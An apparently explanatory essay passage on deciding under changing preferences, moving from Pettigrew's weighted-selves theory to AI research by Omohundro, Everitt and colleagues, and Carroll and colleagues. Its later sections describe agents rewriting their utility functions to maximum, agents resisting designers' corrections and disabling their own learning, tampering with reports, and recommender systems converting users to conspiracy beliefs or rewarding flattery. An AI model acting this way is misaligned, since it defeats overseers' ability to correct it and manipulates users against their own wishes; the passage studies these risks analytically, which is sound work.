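U(study) = 0.1 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.9

U(do not study) = 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.6,

and she should accept. If she leaves out the past self and keeps the other two weights in proportion, studying is worth about 5.7 and not studying 6, so she should decline. A love of chemistry that she no longer has makes the difference.

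Many people will find it hard to accept that past preferences should count. Few would advise a grown man to drive trains because he longed to as a boy. Pettigrew counts past preferences because people benefit from sacrifices their earlier selves made. If the applicant gave up her evenings at school to qualify for university, and now has a choice because of it, she may owe that earlier self something. This reasoning doesn't justify giving weight to a past self who made no sacrifice, such as the boy who only longed to drive trains.

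Pettigrew sets the remaining weights largely by how closely each self is connected to the present one. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he counts shared memories and beliefs as connections, and he adds shared values. A student might despise people who care about money but study business because he expects to care about it later. Pettigrew thinks this student would feel alienated from his own choice if he gave that later self much weight. Oddly, this means that the more studying would change the applicant's values, the less weight she gives the graduate she would become, so a deep transformation counts for less than a shallow one that brings the same satisfaction.

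Pettigrew doesn't think rationality alone constrains the weights much. He relies on a broader idea of what is reasonable, which includes moral considerations. The applicant's answer changes at a weight of 0.6, so if both 0.5 and 0.7 are reasonable, under his theory she may make either choice.

The weights also can't be applied unless the selves' utilities are on a common scale. Pettigrew considers several ways of constructing one. Under the zero-one rule, every self gives 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. Suppose that studying and not studying are the only outcomes, and that the graduate would prefer studying. The applicant's present self and the self who stays at home then both give 1 to not studying. Her present self gives 0 to studying, and the graduate gives it 1. If w is the weight she gives her present self, not studying is worth 1 and studying is worth 1 − w, so she should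 decline unless w is 0, in which case the options tie.

Another method is to look for outcomes whose value to the applicant is likely to have stayed the same. If all her selves feel the same about good health, and the same about a broken leg, these two outcomes can fix both the zero and the unit of their utility scales. She needs a common zero as well as a common unit because the graduate exists only if she accepts. Adding 3 to all the graduate's utilities would therefore make accepting look better, although it would not change any of the graduate's preferences. But a change deep enough to be called transformative may leave few outcomes with the same value to all her selves.

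Pettigrew also answers an objection, based on work by Matthias Hild, that the advice can depend on how finely a person describes the outcomes. Suppose that graduates go into research and teaching equally often. The applicant knows that she would come to love one kind of work, giving it 10 and the other 0, and that she would then have a 0.9 probability of getting the kind she loved. Her later self overlooks this pattern, thinks both jobs equally likely, and so gives studying as a whole 5. If the applicant treats studying as one outcome, her later self contributes 5 to the average. If she lists the two jobs separately and uses her present probabilities, her later self contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9.

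In Pettigrew's example, adopting a child is worth 2 on a coarse description and 0 on a finer one that distinguishes an introverted child from an extroverted one. Not adopting is worth 1 on both. But he gets 0 only by treating the two personalities as equally likely whatever evidence arrives, even when the later self is certain which it is. If the probabilities follow the evidence, as the rest of the example requires, adopting is worth 2 on the finer description as well. The objection therefore works only if the later self misses something, as in the case of the two jobs. Pettigrew answers it by describing outcomes finely enough to include everything any of the person's selves will ever care about, since further detail would then not change any utilities. This is hard to do for someone who doesn't yet know what she may come to care about.

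### Which changes an agent will resist

An agent who scores the future only by her present utility function usually has a reason to keep that function. Suppose a summer school would turn the applicant into someone who wants to study. If she goes, she will accept the place, an outcome to which she now assigns a utility of 4. If she doesn't go, she will decline it, an outcome to which she now assigns 6. By her present utility function, going is worse by 2, even though she would be delighted afterwards. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still pursuing it.

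She would still accept some changes, since a payment worth 3 to her would more than make up for the loss of 2. She might also want the change for its own sake. Pettigrew describes a man who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but who would like to value it a little more. He expects that spending time with a more frivolous friend would move his preferences towards hers, and his present preferences favour that shift.

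New preferences can also help satisfy the old ones. For example, someone who has come to hate unfair offers may get a larger share because the person proposing the split knows this about her.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out which artificial agents would protect their utility functions. Each action in their model combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have next. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, an agent with a utility of 1 at every step has a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

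Their example is a program that plays chess by submitting text, and whose utility is the reward it gets for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, it can also submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose that the program averages 0.6 a step if it leaves its utility function alone. If it makes the change, it stops trying to win and averages 0.1 by the original function. Three kinds of agent would compare the two options differently:

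| Agent | How it scores the future | No change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | by its present function, assuming that it will go on choosing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | by its present function, allowing for the effect of the change on its choices | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that, by its own scoring, it can never do better than to give itself a utility function that is always at the maximum. This result counts against the rule that the applicant should score each option by the preferences it would produce. If a pill would make her give 100 to whatever happened, then under this rule she should take it and disregard the university.

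The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its utility function, so it may ruin the function by accident, while the realistic agent refuses such changes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best plan, every later version of it will also do what is best according to the original function. Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one best plan leaves the function unchanged, whereas their proof covers every best plan. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also leaves open whether the agent might tamper with the reports of its results, as Ring and Orseau's agents did with the delusion box.

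A realistic agent protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. If its designers made a mistake in the function and tried to correct it, the agent would resist. If they designed the function to change as the agent learned what people valued, the agent would have a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learned. It might also remove its methods of exploring the world, since these usually reduce expected utility somewhat.

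The second of these problems depends on whether the learning changes the applicant's beliefs or her utility function. Suppose her utility function already gives a high value to whatever turns out to be worthwhile. Talking to the retired scholar then changes only her beliefs about what is worthwhile, and she can welcome the conversation as she would any other free evidence. If the conversation would instead replace her utility function with a different one, she has a reason to avoid it.

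### When someone else does the changing

Suppose the university's advertising turns the applicant into the graduate who gives studying 9. The university could then point to her satisfaction as proof that the campaign did her good. Nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter their options, such as making one of them the default, raise the same difficulty. One test of a nudge is whether the people it affects approve of it. Pettigrew takes up a worry from Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. He looks for a better test in his weighted averages.

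Averaging gives some protection, but not against someone who can also affect how strongly people feel. If the applicant gives her present self a weight of 0.9, studying is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1x, where x is the graduate's utility for it. That exceeds 6 once x is above 24. If the present self's weight is anything below 1, a later self with strong enough preferences will outweigh it, unless the common scale has an upper limit.

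*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for AI systems that learn to satisfy their users, such as recommender systems, which select the videos or articles a person sees next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which actions move the world from one state to another and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the user's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. The same step can therefore have several scores, and someone has to decide which counts.

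In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He values this at −100 in his natural state and at 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he didn't want it to. No policy is best under both his original and his later reward function.

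Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could have:

| Objective | What scores the system's behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | at each step, the person's preferences at that step | can reward changing her preferences |
| Final | her preferences at the end | ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial | her preferences at the start | can keep her from changing her mind |
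| Natural shifts | the preferences she would have had without the system | gives up on improving them, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time | as for real-time, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | may allow little but inaction |
| Myopic | her present preferences, looking only one step ahead | misses later harm, and makes the system less capable |
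| Privileged | one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | every set of preferences she could come to have, none of which may rank the result below inaction | may allow nothing but inaction |

A system that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can score higher by changing that person, even though the new preferences don't affect its score. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. If he became a poet, he would hate the life and rate it −10 at every step. The system would still score highest by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, because his initial preferences favor that life. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would likewise score highest by keeping him one, and by converting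 him again if he ever recovers.

Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A myopic system will show people clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes them distrust its recommendations later. A system that plans further ahead can take that distrust into account, but it also has time to influence people in slower ways. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a system that can make one permanent change to a person's preferences. If the change would raise her long-run average score above anything possible without it, a system that maximises the real-time objective will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

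They argue that current methods resemble some of these objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to the final objective and can reward flattery or hiding information. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions. Clickbait and flattering chatbots exist, as the argument implies, but we can't tell from this how much of either is due to the choice of objective.

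The last objective in the table, devised by Carroll and colleagues, is the most cautious. The system must choose a policy that every possible self would accept and that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Suppose an AI adviser could make the applicant want to study. The graduate would give the result 9, but her present self gives it 4, less than the 6 she gives to staying at home, so the adviser must do nothing. It must also leave Bob alone, which seems right. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either insist on benefits that every possible self would accept, and often get a system that does nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

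They can't make that decision from the mathematics alone. If Bob's numbers stayed the same but the system gradually interested him in classical music, its influence might seem welcome. Whether the influence is acceptable depends on how the system changes him and what he becomes, which the numbers don't describe.

Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows all of a person's possible reward functions and what that person would have come to want without the system. In practice nobody knows either. Their reward functions score the system's actions but not the change in the person's preferences, though they suggest that later models could score that change too. The man who wants to be less serious could then count the change as a gain, and Bob could count becoming a conspiracy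 theorist as a loss, regardless of what either of them saw along the way.
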